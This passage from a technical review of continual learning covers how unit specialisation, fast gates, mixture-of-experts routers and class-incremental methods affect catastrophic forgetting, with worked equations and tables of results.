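Most methods in the last section keep contexts apart by design, with a separate expert, stored skill or component for each. An ordinary network has no such divisions, since training can change any parameter in any context. Its units could still end up serving different contexts, which would protect old knowledge without extra components. This specialisation is hard to study with real images because nobody can say exactly how similar two sets of images are, so much of the research uses artificial contexts.

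### Two teachers and one student

In the teacher–student framework, a "teacher" network with fixed random weights generates labels, and a "student" network learns from them. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, used two teachers, one for each context. Every network has a single layer of hidden units and computes

$$\phi(x) = \sum_k h_k\; g\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

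The input $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers. Unit $k$ has input weights $w_k$ and output weight $h_k$, and $g$ is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.

In the simplest version, each teacher has one unit and the student has two, so the student has enough units for both contexts. The similarity $V$ is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights. At $V = 1$ these weights are identical, and at $V = 0$ one teacher's answers don't help predict the other's.

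The student keeps its hidden units throughout, but at the switch it gets a new set of output weights, called a head, and the old head stays fixed. This makes the setup task-incremental learning with a known context boundary. Any forgetting comes from changes to the shared hidden units.

When $D$ is large, the random details average out and a small set of equations predicts the student's error throughout training. Both these equations and simulations with 10,000 inputs showed the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had reported the same pattern in image classifiers in 2020.

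### Re-using a unit or activating an idle one

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*. While the student learns the first context, one of its units aligns with the first teacher and the other stays almost inactive. After the switch, the student can learn the second context by turning the specialised unit towards the new teacher (re-use) or by training the idle unit (activation). Re-use causes forgetting because the first context's head still depends on the specialised unit.

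The training equations show why similarity favours re-use. A unit's input weights change in proportion to its output weight in the new head, which starts near zero. That output weight grows at first in proportion to the average product of the unit's response and the new labels. For the specialised unit, this average is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{V}{2}$$

which is 0 at $V = 0$, 0.16 at $V = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $V = 1$. For the idle unit, it is close to zero at any similarity. If the contexts are similar, the specialised unit is therefore useful immediately and starts to move, which leaves less error for the idle unit to correct. If they are unrelated, the specialised unit has no head start. The idle unit then learns faster, because an S-shaped function is steepest near zero.

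Re-use also does less damage when the contexts are similar. If the specialised unit aligns fully with the new teacher, the average error on the old context (half the squared difference) is $\frac13 - \frac2\pi\arcsin\frac V2$. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that the probability of re-use equals $V$. This rule is made up, since real students re-use the unit only partly.

| Similarity $V$ | Probability of re-use | Old-context error after full re-use | Expected forgetting |
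|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting peaks in the middle, where re-use is both fairly likely and fairly harmful.

The simulations followed this pattern. With unrelated teachers, the specialised unit barely moved, then returned to its old position, while the idle unit aligned with the second teacher. With identical teachers, the specialised unit moved briefly while the new head was training, then returned, and the other unit stayed mostly idle. At intermediate similarity, both units moved, and the specialised one ended up away from the first teacher.

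Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also tested the idea on pictures of clothing. A network with eight hidden units first learned to tell T-shirts from sandals. It then trained on blends of those pictures with pictures of pullovers and trainers, and the proportions of the blend determined how similar the second context was to the first. The researchers measured a unit's importance by how much the error rose when they switched it off. After the first context, the network relied mostly on one or two units. The more similar the second context was, the more the network tended to rely on the same units, although this varied a lot among the 200 runs. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity.

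### What similarity does to replay and to new learning

Replay also worked less well at intermediate similarity. A student that alternated between old and new examples did very well when the teachers were nearly identical or unrelated, but in between it did worse on the old context than a student with a strong elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty, which holds important weights near their old values. Resetting the student to random weights and training it on both contexts worked better than continuing from what it had learned. So replay can be a poor choice when a network starts from a solution that is partly right for the new context.

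Old knowledge can also interfere with new learning. In the simulations of Lee, Goldt and Saxe, students initially learned the second context faster if it resembled the first. But only students with nearly unrelated teachers learned it fully, while the others got stuck at a higher error. A student starting from random weights would have learned the same context without difficulty.

Two contexts can also be similar in the features they need or in the output weights they use. A network could use the same features, with different output weights, to sort digits into odd and even or into low and high. It would need different features to count blue squares and red circles, but could use the same output weights. In simulations of larger networks that varied both kinds of similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal, for a given total similarity. A single similarity score for two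 contexts therefore isn't enough to predict how much a network will forget.

### How the initial weights decide a race

The explanation based on re-use assumes that units specialise, and Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expected it to fail if the units don't. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that specialisation depends heavily on the network's initial weights. By choosing these weights, they produced a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, that specialised and a network of S-shaped units that did not. Earlier work had suggested that S-shaped units specialise and ReLU units do not.

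They explain this with a simpler network that has two hidden units and is linear because it has no $g$. Each unit forms a pathway from the inputs to the output and contributes $h\,(w\cdot x)$. Both pathways learn the same relationship, so the more one learns, the less is left for the other to learn. If the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one has learned much, the slower one contributes little and the network has specialised. Otherwise, both pathways learn part of the relationship.

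The speed of a pathway depends on the imbalance between its output and input weights:

$$\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$$

In each small gradient step, $h$ changes in proportion to $w$, and $w$ changes in proportion to $h$. As a result, $h^2$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ rise or fall by the same amount, and $\lambda$ keeps its initial value throughout training. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the learning speed is governed by

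$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the relationship still to be learned.

Suppose that $s = 1$ and the two pathways have imbalances of 3 and 0. Their values of $k$ are then 3.6 and 2. Once the first pathway has learned 90% of the relationship, only $s = 0.1$ remains, and $k$ for the second falls to 0.2. A modest early lead by the first pathway can therefore almost stop the second from learning. The analysis covers only cases where the output weight is larger than the input weight. Larger input weights tend to produce "lazy" learning, in which the hidden units' responses hardly change.

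In two-unit students with S-shaped or ReLU units, specialisation depended most on how unequal the two initial output weights were, though the overall size of the initial weights also mattered. If one unit started with nearly all the output weight, it usually learned the teacher alone. If the output weights were equal, both units learned it.

Jarvis and colleagues found a related effect in a larger network, an autoencoder with 2,048 hidden units that learned to reproduce the internal features of another network trained on handwritten digits. When its output weights started larger than its input weights, each unit responded to fewer images, although the loss did not reward this. But a unit that responds to few images may still serve more than one context.

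### Forgetting when units do not specialise

If both units learn the first teacher, neither is free to learn the second context. Training on that context then overwrites both units, and does more damage the more the contexts differ. In the simulations of Jarvis and colleagues, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose, with no peak at intermediate similarity. An unspecialised student therefore forgets most when the contexts are unrelated, a case that a specialised student handles well.

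Specialisation in the first context isn't enough by itself. A new head that starts with a large weight on one unit and little on the other can push the student into re-use at any similarity, and forgetting then again falls steadily as similarity increases. Jarvis and colleagues found curves of both shapes in a small test on real digits, in which a network learned one set of five digits and then a second set that shared between zero and five digits with the first.

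It would be convenient if a peak at intermediate similarity proved that a network had specialised, but it doesn't. Even the linear model with two weights, which has no hidden units at all, has such a peak. Recall that context A had the input (1, 0), context B had the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, −1) solved both. Suppose that we rotate B's input to an angle $\theta$ from A's and adjust its target so that (1, −1) remains a solution. After training on A and then B, the loss on A is

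$$\tfrac12\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$$

This is zero when the inputs are at right angles, approaches zero as they become parallel, and is largest at 45°, the angle in the original example.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* uses students with ten hidden units and teachers with five. After brief training, the student's units had not specialised in particular teacher units, but forgetting still peaked at intermediate similarity. With 40 times as much training on the first context, the units specialised. When students were compared at equal progress on the second context, forgetting then fell steadily as similarity rose.

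This appears to contradict Jarvis and colleagues, but the second head probably explains much of the difference. In the longer runs, this head started with large weights on the units that had learned the first context and zero weight on the rest, which strongly favours re-use. The curve probably depends on the initial weights, the length of training and how forgetting is measured, as well as on specialisation.

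### Why EWC works better with specialised units

In these networks, the importance that EWC gives to a unit's input weights is proportional to the square of its output weight, other things being equal. Suppose that two students give identical answers in the first context:

| Student | Output weights | Relative importance of each unit | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Holds one unit and leaves the other free |
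| Unspecialised | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Holds both units equally |

A strong penalty protects the old context in the specialised student and still leaves a unit free to learn the new one, but in the unspecialised student any penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting also prevents learning.

Jarvis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations at intermediate similarity. With specialised units, penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 gave low error in both contexts. Without specialisation, a strength of 1 preserved performance in the old context but prevented the network from learning the new one, and a strength of 0.000001 led to catastrophic forgetting. A poor result for EWC may therefore be due to the network's initial weights as much as to the method.

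### Evidence from deeper networks

The LoRA study also tested whether protecting particular units helps in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The network first learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100, then five more contexts of ten classes each, with a separate head for each context. Each layer's units are grouped into channels, and the units in a channel detect the same feature in different parts of an image. After the first context, the researchers froze the half of each layer's channels that mattered most to that context. They froze another 5% after each later context. "New-context accuracy" below is the average accuracy on the five later contexts, each measured just after the network learned it.

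| Training method | Final accuracy | New-context accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 74.5% | 89.1% | −15.9 points |
| All weights except in frozen channels | 78.3% | 84.9% | −7.2 points |
| LoRA | 75.2% | 85.9% | −11.9 points |
| LoRA, with frozen channels | 78.7% | 84.3% | −6.1 points |

Freezing the important channels roughly halved the loss of old accuracy, but also hindered new learning somewhat. In the two-layer model, freezing the least important units made LoRA forget more than freezing none, so the effect depended on which units were frozen.

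The result most relevant to ordinary networks comes from plain LoRA, with no channels frozen. About half of the total change fell on the half of the channels that mattered most to the first context, so low-rank training did not steer new learning towards the less important channels. Freezing channels did not protect them completely, because they received inputs from earlier layers that were still changing.

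*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence from another image network. If networks readily used idle units for new contexts, wider networks should forget less because they have more units to spare. Extra width reduced forgetting under the usual scaling, which makes features change less as width grows (lazier learning). It did not help when the network was scaled so that features changed as much at every width. This suggests that spare units alone are not enough to reduce forgetting, although the experiment did not measure which units served which context.

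Applying these results to large language models requires further assumptions. The theory assumes that single units specialise, but Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that clusters of units or whole subnetworks may do so in other networks. Jarvis and colleagues cite Golden Gate Claude as an extreme case of specialised representation. In this 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified its language model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. That representation was a pattern across many units, and it stood for a concept, not a context. The demonstration shows that large models can have very specific internal features, but not that new training will leave those features unchanged.

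All the teacher–student experiments switch contexts abruptly and give the student a new head at the switch, which is the bigger gap for unlabelled streams. Under slow drift, each moment's context is almost identical to the one before, so the theory would predict re-use at every step. A specialised unit could then follow the data from summer to winter, and the idle unit that might have preserved the summer context would stay unused.

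## Gates and experts that learn to divide the contexts

A network with gates that turn its modules up or down doesn't need a new head at every context switch. If the same errors train both the gates and the modules, the network may learn on its own which module belongs to which context.

### A linear network with fast gates

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, analysed a simple network of this kind. Its output is

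$$y = \sum_p c_p\, W_p\, x$$

Each module is a matrix $W_p$, and its gate $c_p$ is a single number. Gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the squared error, but the gates learn faster than the weights. One penalty discourages negative gate values, and another keeps the overall size of the gates close to 1.

Without the first penalty, the gates could solve both contexts with barely specialised modules. For example, if the correct output is (1, 0) in context A and (0, 1) in context B, and the modules produce (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), gates of 3 and −2 give exactly (1, 0). The second penalty stops the network from doubling a gate and halving its module's output, which would leave the network's output unchanged. Neither penalty requires specialisation, since in the main version gates of 1 and 0 incur the same penalty as two gates of one half.

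### Switching from one context to the other

Let $\varepsilon$ be the target minus the output. If we ignore the penalties, each gate changes in proportion to $w_p\cdot\varepsilon$, where $w_p$ is the module's own output, and each module changes in proportion to $c_p\,\varepsilon$. A gate therefore opens if its module would reduce the error, and a module learns more the further its gate is open and nothing when it is closed.

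The table shows the first push on each part of the network when the target switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

| | Specialised modules | Identical modules |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gates | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Error after the switch | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Push on the gates | −1 and +1 | 0 and 0 |
| Push on the modules | (−1, 1) and (0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.25) on both |

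When the modules are specialised, the first gate closes and the second opens. If they are identical, the gates get no signal, so the network can adapt only by changing its weights. The result is similar if both modules have fully learned context A and are at (1, 0), because both gates then get the same push of −1, which favours neither module.

The specialised network isn't completely protected from forgetting. When the context changes, the gate of module 1 is still open, so the first weight updates change that module and start to overwrite what it learned in the old context. Fast gates limit this forgetting by closing before the slower weights have changed much.

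Sandbrink and colleagues derived a formula for this protection. Let $\bar w$ measure specialisation, from 0 for identical modules to 1 for fully specialised ones, and let $\bar c = c_1 - c_2$. If the network starts fully specialised and its two modules stay equally specialised, then

$$\bar w = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\left(1-\bar c^{\,2}\right)}$$

where $\tau_c$ and $\tau_w$ are the time scales on which the gates and weights learn. Specialisation is lowest halfway through the switch, when the gates are equal. It falls to 0.71 if gates and weights learn at the same speed, but only to 0.97 if the gates are ten times as fast. In the main simulation they were about 43 times as fast.

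### How specialisation starts

A small initial difference between the modules is enough to start the process. For example, suppose the modules start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), with both gates at one half. When the context switches to B, whose target is (0, 1), the first gate gets a push of −0.1 and the second a push of +0.1. The second gate then opens slightly more than the first, so the second module learns more of B. When A returns, the first gate opens further and the first module learns more of A. Because the modules now differ more, the next switch moves the gates faster, which makes the modules specialise further.

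In the simulations, two contexts alternated for 20 blocks, and the network received no context labels or signals of when the context changed. In the early blocks, both modules relearned the current context after each switch while the gates drifted. Later, each module settled on one context and the network responded to each switch mostly by changing its gates, so it adapted faster and faster. A control network, whose gates learned as slowly as its weights and had no penalties, kept overwriting what its modules had learned.

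That control removed both the gates' speed and the penalties, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore varied gate speed and penalty strength separately, and found that specialisation depended on both. If the modules are large enough, the gates learn faster even without a higher learning rate, because a gate's gradient adds up contributions from its whole module.

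The gates are also easier to learn when the network has the right number of modules. With four modules and two contexts, several modules shared each context unless an added penalty on large weights shut down the redundant ones. A network with fewer modules than contexts can't store a separate solution for each context.

### Long blocks instead of mixed data

The gated network needs to see the contexts in separate blocks to specialise, and longer blocks produced more specialisation when Sandbrink and colleagues held total training time constant. The usual remedy for forgetting is instead to mix the contexts. In the linear theory of Evron and colleagues, even a random order makes forgetting fade.

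Longer blocks help the modules separate, even though a longer block in context A is followed by an equally long block in B, which might be expected to undo its effect. They help because the modules separate slowly at the start of a block and faster later on. At first the gates are nearly equal, so both modules learn the same thing. As the better module's gate opens, that module starts to learn more than the other.

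For short blocks, the separation gained in each block grows roughly with the square of its length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the gain per block but halves the number of blocks, so the total gain doubles. In the limit of extremely short blocks, the modules do not separate at all. This calculation assumes that blocks are much shorter than the time the gates take to change, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

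Real streams may not provide such blocks. Seasons last long enough to be learned one at a time, but a blurry stream mixes contexts within each batch, which leaves the gates little basis for separating them. Sandbrink and colleagues tested only sudden switches.

### New combinations and a small non-linear test

Once the modules have specialised, the gates can combine them. Sandbrink and colleagues trained a network with three modules on contexts A, B and C, then moved it to A + B, A + C and B + C. The network closed the unneeded gate and opened the other two equally, so it learned these sums much faster than the control. SPIRE, the controller described earlier, searches for such sums explicitly, whereas here gradient descent on the gates finds them. In another test, each new context took some of its outputs from one old context and some from another. The network could learn these too, but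 only with a separate gate for each output.

The main experiments used unrelated contexts. Specialisation weakened gradually as the contexts became more similar. Overlap was less of a problem when the contexts shared distinct parts. A network trained only on sums of two parts still learned a module for each part.

For a non-linear test, Sandbrink and colleagues added two gated modules to an image network pretrained on MNIST. One context used the usual digit labels. The other relabelled the even digits as 0 to 4 and the odd digits as 5 to 9, so a picture of a "3" had the label 6. After the first few switches, the gated network quickly recovered its accuracy on the usual labels, while the control had to relearn them each time. Two similar tests with pictures of clothing also worked.

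The pictures are the same in both contexts, but the gates respond to a switch because the errors change. Their main limitation is that they depend on these errors and not on the current input, so after a switch the network can adjust them only once it receives correct answers. It could not choose the right module for a single unlabelled test image, as class-incremental tests require. The experiments were also small, with two contexts, two modules and pretrained features.

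### Recombining modules by inference

In *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) choose modules for a new task by probabilistic inference instead of gradient descent. The modules are small recurrent networks, and the gate is another recurrent network that learns which module tends to follow which and how long each one runs. None of the networks receives a task label.

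In one experiment, the model had to track a list of six numbers. At each step, a hidden rule shifted the list by zero to five places, and the input then added new random numbers to it. Each task used three of the six shifts in sequence, and each shift always ran for a fixed number of steps, between three and five. The model learned all six shifts and their durations from the training tasks.

To solve a new task, the model keeps its weights fixed and searches for the sequence of modules that best explains the data. It uses a particle filter, which works as follows:

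1. The filter holds many candidate sequences, called particles.
2. At each step, the gating network proposes the next module for each particle.
3. The chosen modules predict the next output. Particles that predict it well are copied, and the others tend to disappear.

When one shift has just finished its usual three steps, the other five are about equally likely, so each has about a fifth of the particles. The next output will usually fit only one of these five shifts, and nearly all the surviving particles will then represent that shift.

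The model inferred new tasks from a single example, even when it received the correct output at only a few steps. It could also solve tasks four times as long as those in training. A standard recurrent network could not learn even the training tasks without task labels, and with labels it learned them but failed on new tasks. A version of the model without the gating network worked when it received every correct output but not when feedback was sparse, so the full model relied on the learned order and durations when feedback was missing. A second experiment, in which the model traced paths made of short movements, gave similar results.

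Solving a task this way cannot cause forgetting, because no weights change. But Bakermans and colleagues first trained the modules on the whole family of tasks, not on one context after another, and fixed the number of modules in advance. Training could be unstable because the gating network can't learn when to use a module that doesn't yet do anything useful, and a module can't learn a consistent function if the gating keeps changing. They suggest adding a module whenever the existing ones fail to explain the data, but leave this to future work.

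### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts also chooses among modules, but its gates depend on the current input. A router gives each expert a score, and the network uses only the few experts with the highest scores. Many large language models have routers in many of their layers, each choosing experts for every token. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. A standard mixture has a fixed number of experts, whereas the method of Lee and colleagues adds experts using a Dirichlet process.

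The training loss does little to make the experts divide the data by context. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the identification problem. A mixture trained on a shop's searches could have one expert for summer and one for winter, or one for short queries and one for long ones. Both divisions might fit the data equally well, but only the first protects what the model learned in summer during the winter, because in the second both experts keep training all year.

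The router may also send almost everything to a few experts, which researchers call expert collapse. An expert that does slightly better at the start gets more data, improves faster and then gets still more. Designers usually counter this with a balancing penalty, such as

$$\alpha M \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m P_m$$

where $M$ is the number of experts, $f_m$ is the share of the data that expert $m$ receives, and $P_m$ is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is $\alpha$. If one expert gets everything, it is $4\alpha$.

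Balancing the load across experts doesn't guarantee useful specialisation, since choosing experts at random would also balance it. Balancing can also work against specialisation in a stream with long contexts. If the balancing penalty applies to each batch separately, it encourages the gate to spread a batch of only winter data over all the experts, including the one for summer.

### Why the router may have to stop learning

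*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves when a mixture can divide the contexts successfully. In its model, each context is a linear regression problem, and a randomly chosen context arrives in every round. The data from each context contain a distinctive signal that the router can learn to recognise. The router picks one expert, which trains until it fits the new data perfectly, as in the linear theory of forgetting.

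The router's loss includes a balancing penalty and a "locality" term, which measures how far the chosen expert had to move:

$$\sum_m \pi_m \left\lVert w_t^{(m)} - w_{t-1}^{(m)} \right\rVert$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the router's probability for expert $m$, and $w_t^{(m)}$ are that expert's weights after round $t$. If winter data change the summer expert's weights a lot, the router becomes less likely to send winter data to that expert again. The weights of an expert that already fits winter data barely change, so the penalty for choosing it is small.

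Li and colleagues prove that when there are more experts than contexts, each expert settles on one context after a number of rounds proportional to the number of experts, and its weights then stop changing. When there are fewer experts than contexts, each expert takes a group of similar contexts and its weights keep changing slightly.

The router must then stop learning. Once the experts no longer move, the locality term is zero, and the balancing penalty is the only part of the loss that still affects the router. It gradually makes the scores more equal until the router can't tell the experts apart. The table shows how the gap between the scores of experts for different contexts compares with the random noise that the router adds to encourage exploration. It uses the theory's growth rates, ignores constant factors, and sets $\sigma_0$, which measures how much the contexts differ, to 0.01:

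| Time | Gap between scores | Router noise |
|---|---|---|
| After the experts have divided the contexts | $\sigma_0^{0.75} \approx 0.03$ | $\sigma_0^{1.25} \approx 0.003$ |
| About ten times as many rounds later | $\sigma_0^{1.75} \approx 0.0003$ | $\sigma_0^{1.25} \approx 0.003$ |

At first the gap is ten times the noise, so the router chooses correctly. Later the gap is only a tenth of the noise, so the router chooses almost at random and the experts start to overwrite what they have learned.

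In simulations with six contexts, forgetting rose while the router explored, then fell almost to zero if the router stopped learning. If the router kept learning, forgetting fluctuated widely. An experiment with neural networks and CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern.

More experts may not help. The theory requires on the order of $N\ln N$ experts to cover $N$ contexts, because experts take on contexts partly by chance. Each expert beyond that lengthens the exploration, during which experts overwrite one another's contexts. In the simulations, 20 experts took longer to settle than 10 and performed no better in the end.

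These results depend on contexts that keep returning in random order. A router that has stopped learning would have to resume before it could learn where to send a new context. On an unlabelled stream, this requires a change detector or some other sign that the context is new. The need to stop learning also comes from this particular combination of losses. A balancing penalty that faded once the experts had settled might remove that need, though Li and colleagues did not analyse one.

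### Router drift in language models

If the router changes, it can send an old input to the wrong expert even though the right one still exists. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this "router drift" from "expert drift", in which new training overwrites the experts themselves. They added small LoRA experts to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and trained it on eight tasks in turn.

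With each new task, the router's choice of experts for questions from the first task, ScienceQA, moved further from the original pattern. Retraining only the router on ScienceQA, with the experts frozen, didn't return accuracy to its original level, so the experts must have changed too.

Some of this expert drift may be only a change in answer format. After the second task, the ordinary mixture tended to answer "a" where ScienceQA required "A", and 70.6% of the answers with the right meaning were marked wrong only because of capitalisation. Accuracy recovered after a task with capitalised answers and fell again after the fifth task, whose answers were mostly in lower case. The largest drops in the retrained-router test also came after the second and fifth tasks, so the experts probably still had much of the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

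SAME limits changes to the router and experts in the directions that mattered for earlier inputs, and temporarily freezes some experts. Adding these protections one at a time raised average final accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of LoRA experts | 50.6% |
| With a stabilised router | 61.3% |
| With protected experts as well | 65.9% |
| With some experts temporarily frozen as well | 66.8% |

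The router accounts for about two thirds of the gain, but Xie and colleagues added it before the other protections, and a different order might divide the gain differently. On a newer benchmark of ten tasks, SAME's advantage over the ordinary mixture was only 2 points. They also acknowledge that the method needs more work when task boundaries are ambiguous.

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, describe the two kinds of drift as a joint process in which the router's preferences and the experts change together and gradually lose their early specialisation. A single router also seems to work poorly with many tasks. In *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), replacing the separate routers for each task with one expanding router sharply reduced performance over 100 tasks.

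### Does freezing the router help?

Tokens can still go to different experts when the router is frozen, because its inputs can change. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, measured this in a language model that uses about 500 million parameters per token. They trained it further on books, mathematics, code or German, and counted how often tokens from the new domain went to a different set of experts than before. When the router was trained too, 30.7% of these assignments changed, and when it was frozen, 21.7% still did because earlier layers had changed the representations that reached it. Further training on the original kind of data changed 11%. These figures describe tokens from the new domain, so they don't measure how many old inputs went to the wrong expert.

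*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that freezing the router severely limits adaptation, and recommends a mild penalty on changes to the router's scores during the transition between tasks. Applying that penalty requires knowing when the transition happens. Chu and colleagues' results don't support such a strong objection to freezing. Their mixture with frozen routers improved on the new domains by 0.734 nats on average, almost exactly as much as a dense model (0.735), which uses all its parameters on every token and had all of them trained. The dense model forgot 21% more than the mixture.

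The mixture's advantage probably doesn't come from having one expert per domain. Chu and colleagues found that the choice of expert reveals, on average, only 0.25 of a possible 2.32 bits about which of five text collections a token came from. Giving tokens one another's routing made the model's predictions far worse, so the experts were not interchangeable, but they had mostly specialised in something other than the domain. The first layer had also collapsed despite a balancing mechanism. Each token uses three of that layer's 24 experts, but two experts each received about 70% of the tokens and one received none.

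The largest of these studies found little sign that routers make forgetting worse. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, trained four mixtures on 400 billion tokens of English and then on 200 billion tokens of German or code. The mixtures were surprisingly robust to the change, even without replay, and their routers kept the load reasonably balanced across experts. When 40% of the second-stage data was replayed English, a mixture trained on German reached the same average loss, 1.90, as one retrained from scratch on both languages, and used a third of the computation.

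This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on router drift. Thérien and colleagues studied a single change with a huge amount of data and mainly measured how well the models predicted text. Xie and colleagues trained small added experts on a series of narrow tasks without replay, and scored exact answers, so a change of format could ruin the scores. Router drift is therefore a risk in some kinds of fine-tuning, but it isn't inevitable in mixtures of experts.

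Protecting the router and experts would not prevent forgetting in the rest of the network. In a standard mixture, every token passes through the same attention layers, which *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies as another source of forgetting. *LEGO*, a method for adapting mixtures to new domains, adds new experts, directs the new data towards them and keeps the old experts close to their previous weights. It requires the new data to be identified, so on an unlabelled stream it would depend on change detection or context inference.

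## Class-incremental learning: telling apart classes never seen together

A network can keep everything it has learned and still fail at class-incremental learning. Suppose it learns to tell the digit 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and forgets nothing. It has still never trained on 1s and 2s together, although a test image could show either.

The usual loss function does not fill this gap. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

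$$P(0) = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_0-s_1)}}$$

Scores of 5 and 2 therefore give the same probability as scores of 105 and 102. If training on 2s and 3s adjusts only a second pair of scores, nothing puts the two pairs on a common scale. A network whose first pair of scores were near 100 would classify every digit as a 0 or a 1, even if it could tell 0s from 1s and 2s from 3s perfectly.

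Adjusting all the scores in every batch causes a different error. The scores of absent classes keep falling, as they did for the missing cats, so the network ends up choosing only between 2 and 3.

### The 2022 comparison

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues tested twelve methods on Split MNIST. They tested all but one, which needed too much computation, on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten contexts of ten classes each. Every method had context labels during training and used a similar network. For CIFAR-100, the layers that extract visual features were pretrained on the ten different classes of CIFAR-10 and then frozen. Replay could store 100 images per class, a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training data. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 runs for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-100.

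| Method | MNIST, task-incremental | MNIST, domain-incremental | MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Separate small networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
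| Class templates | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| Training on everything at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

A network that recognises only the last two of ten digits scores 20%. EWC scored about the same in class-incremental learning, so it barely helped there, although it was nearly perfect when the network was given the context.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind fail because they only preserve old distinctions and never create the missing ones. Replay creates them during training by including old and new classes in the same loss. Class templates leave the comparison until test time, so each template can be learned without reference to the other classes. The version in the table learns a separate generative model of each class, then picks the class whose model gives the image the highest probability.

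On CIFAR-100, templates came within three points of training on all the data at once, though they used up to three times as many parameters as the other methods. Another method also learned a generative model of the image features, but used it to generate examples of old classes for replay, and reached only 25.8%.

### Multiplying two probabilities

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two parts. Let $x$ be an image and let $j$ be a class that belongs to context $k$. Because each class belongs to only one context,

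$$P(j \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x)$$

The first factor is within-context prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is context prediction. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right class given the right context, but only 0.60 to the right context, the right class gets an overall probability of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the two losses add:

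$$-\ln 0.57 = -\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.60 = 0.051 + 0.511 = 0.562$$

Context prediction accounts for 91% of the loss here. Perfect within-context prediction would raise the final probability only to 0.60, while raising the probability for context prediction to 0.95 would bring it to 0.90.

A model can choose the right class even when it gives a wrong context a higher probability, so its overall accuracy need not equal its accuracy at identifying contexts multiplied by its accuracy within them. For example, if the right context has a probability of 0.40 and the right class within it 0.95, the product is 0.38. If a wrong context has a probability of 0.60 but its best class only 0.55, the product is 0.33, so the model still chooses the right class. For CN-DPM on CIFAR-10, multiplying the share of contexts identified correctly (48.2%) by the right expert's accuracy (88.2%) gives 42.5%, slightly below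 the actual accuracy of 45.2%.

### Detectors as context predictors

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input does not come from the same distribution as a model's training data. A learner could train one detector per context and assign each image to the context whose detector gives it the highest score for similarity to its training data. Kim and colleagues prove that good out-of-distribution detection implies good context prediction, and vice versa.

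Each context's predicted probability can serve as the output of that context's detector, because if the right context has a probability of 0.9, the others share only the remaining 0.1.

For the other direction, let $q_k$ be the probability that detector $k$ gives to the image belonging to its context, and let $r$ be the right context. Dividing each output by the total gives context probabilities. The loss is then

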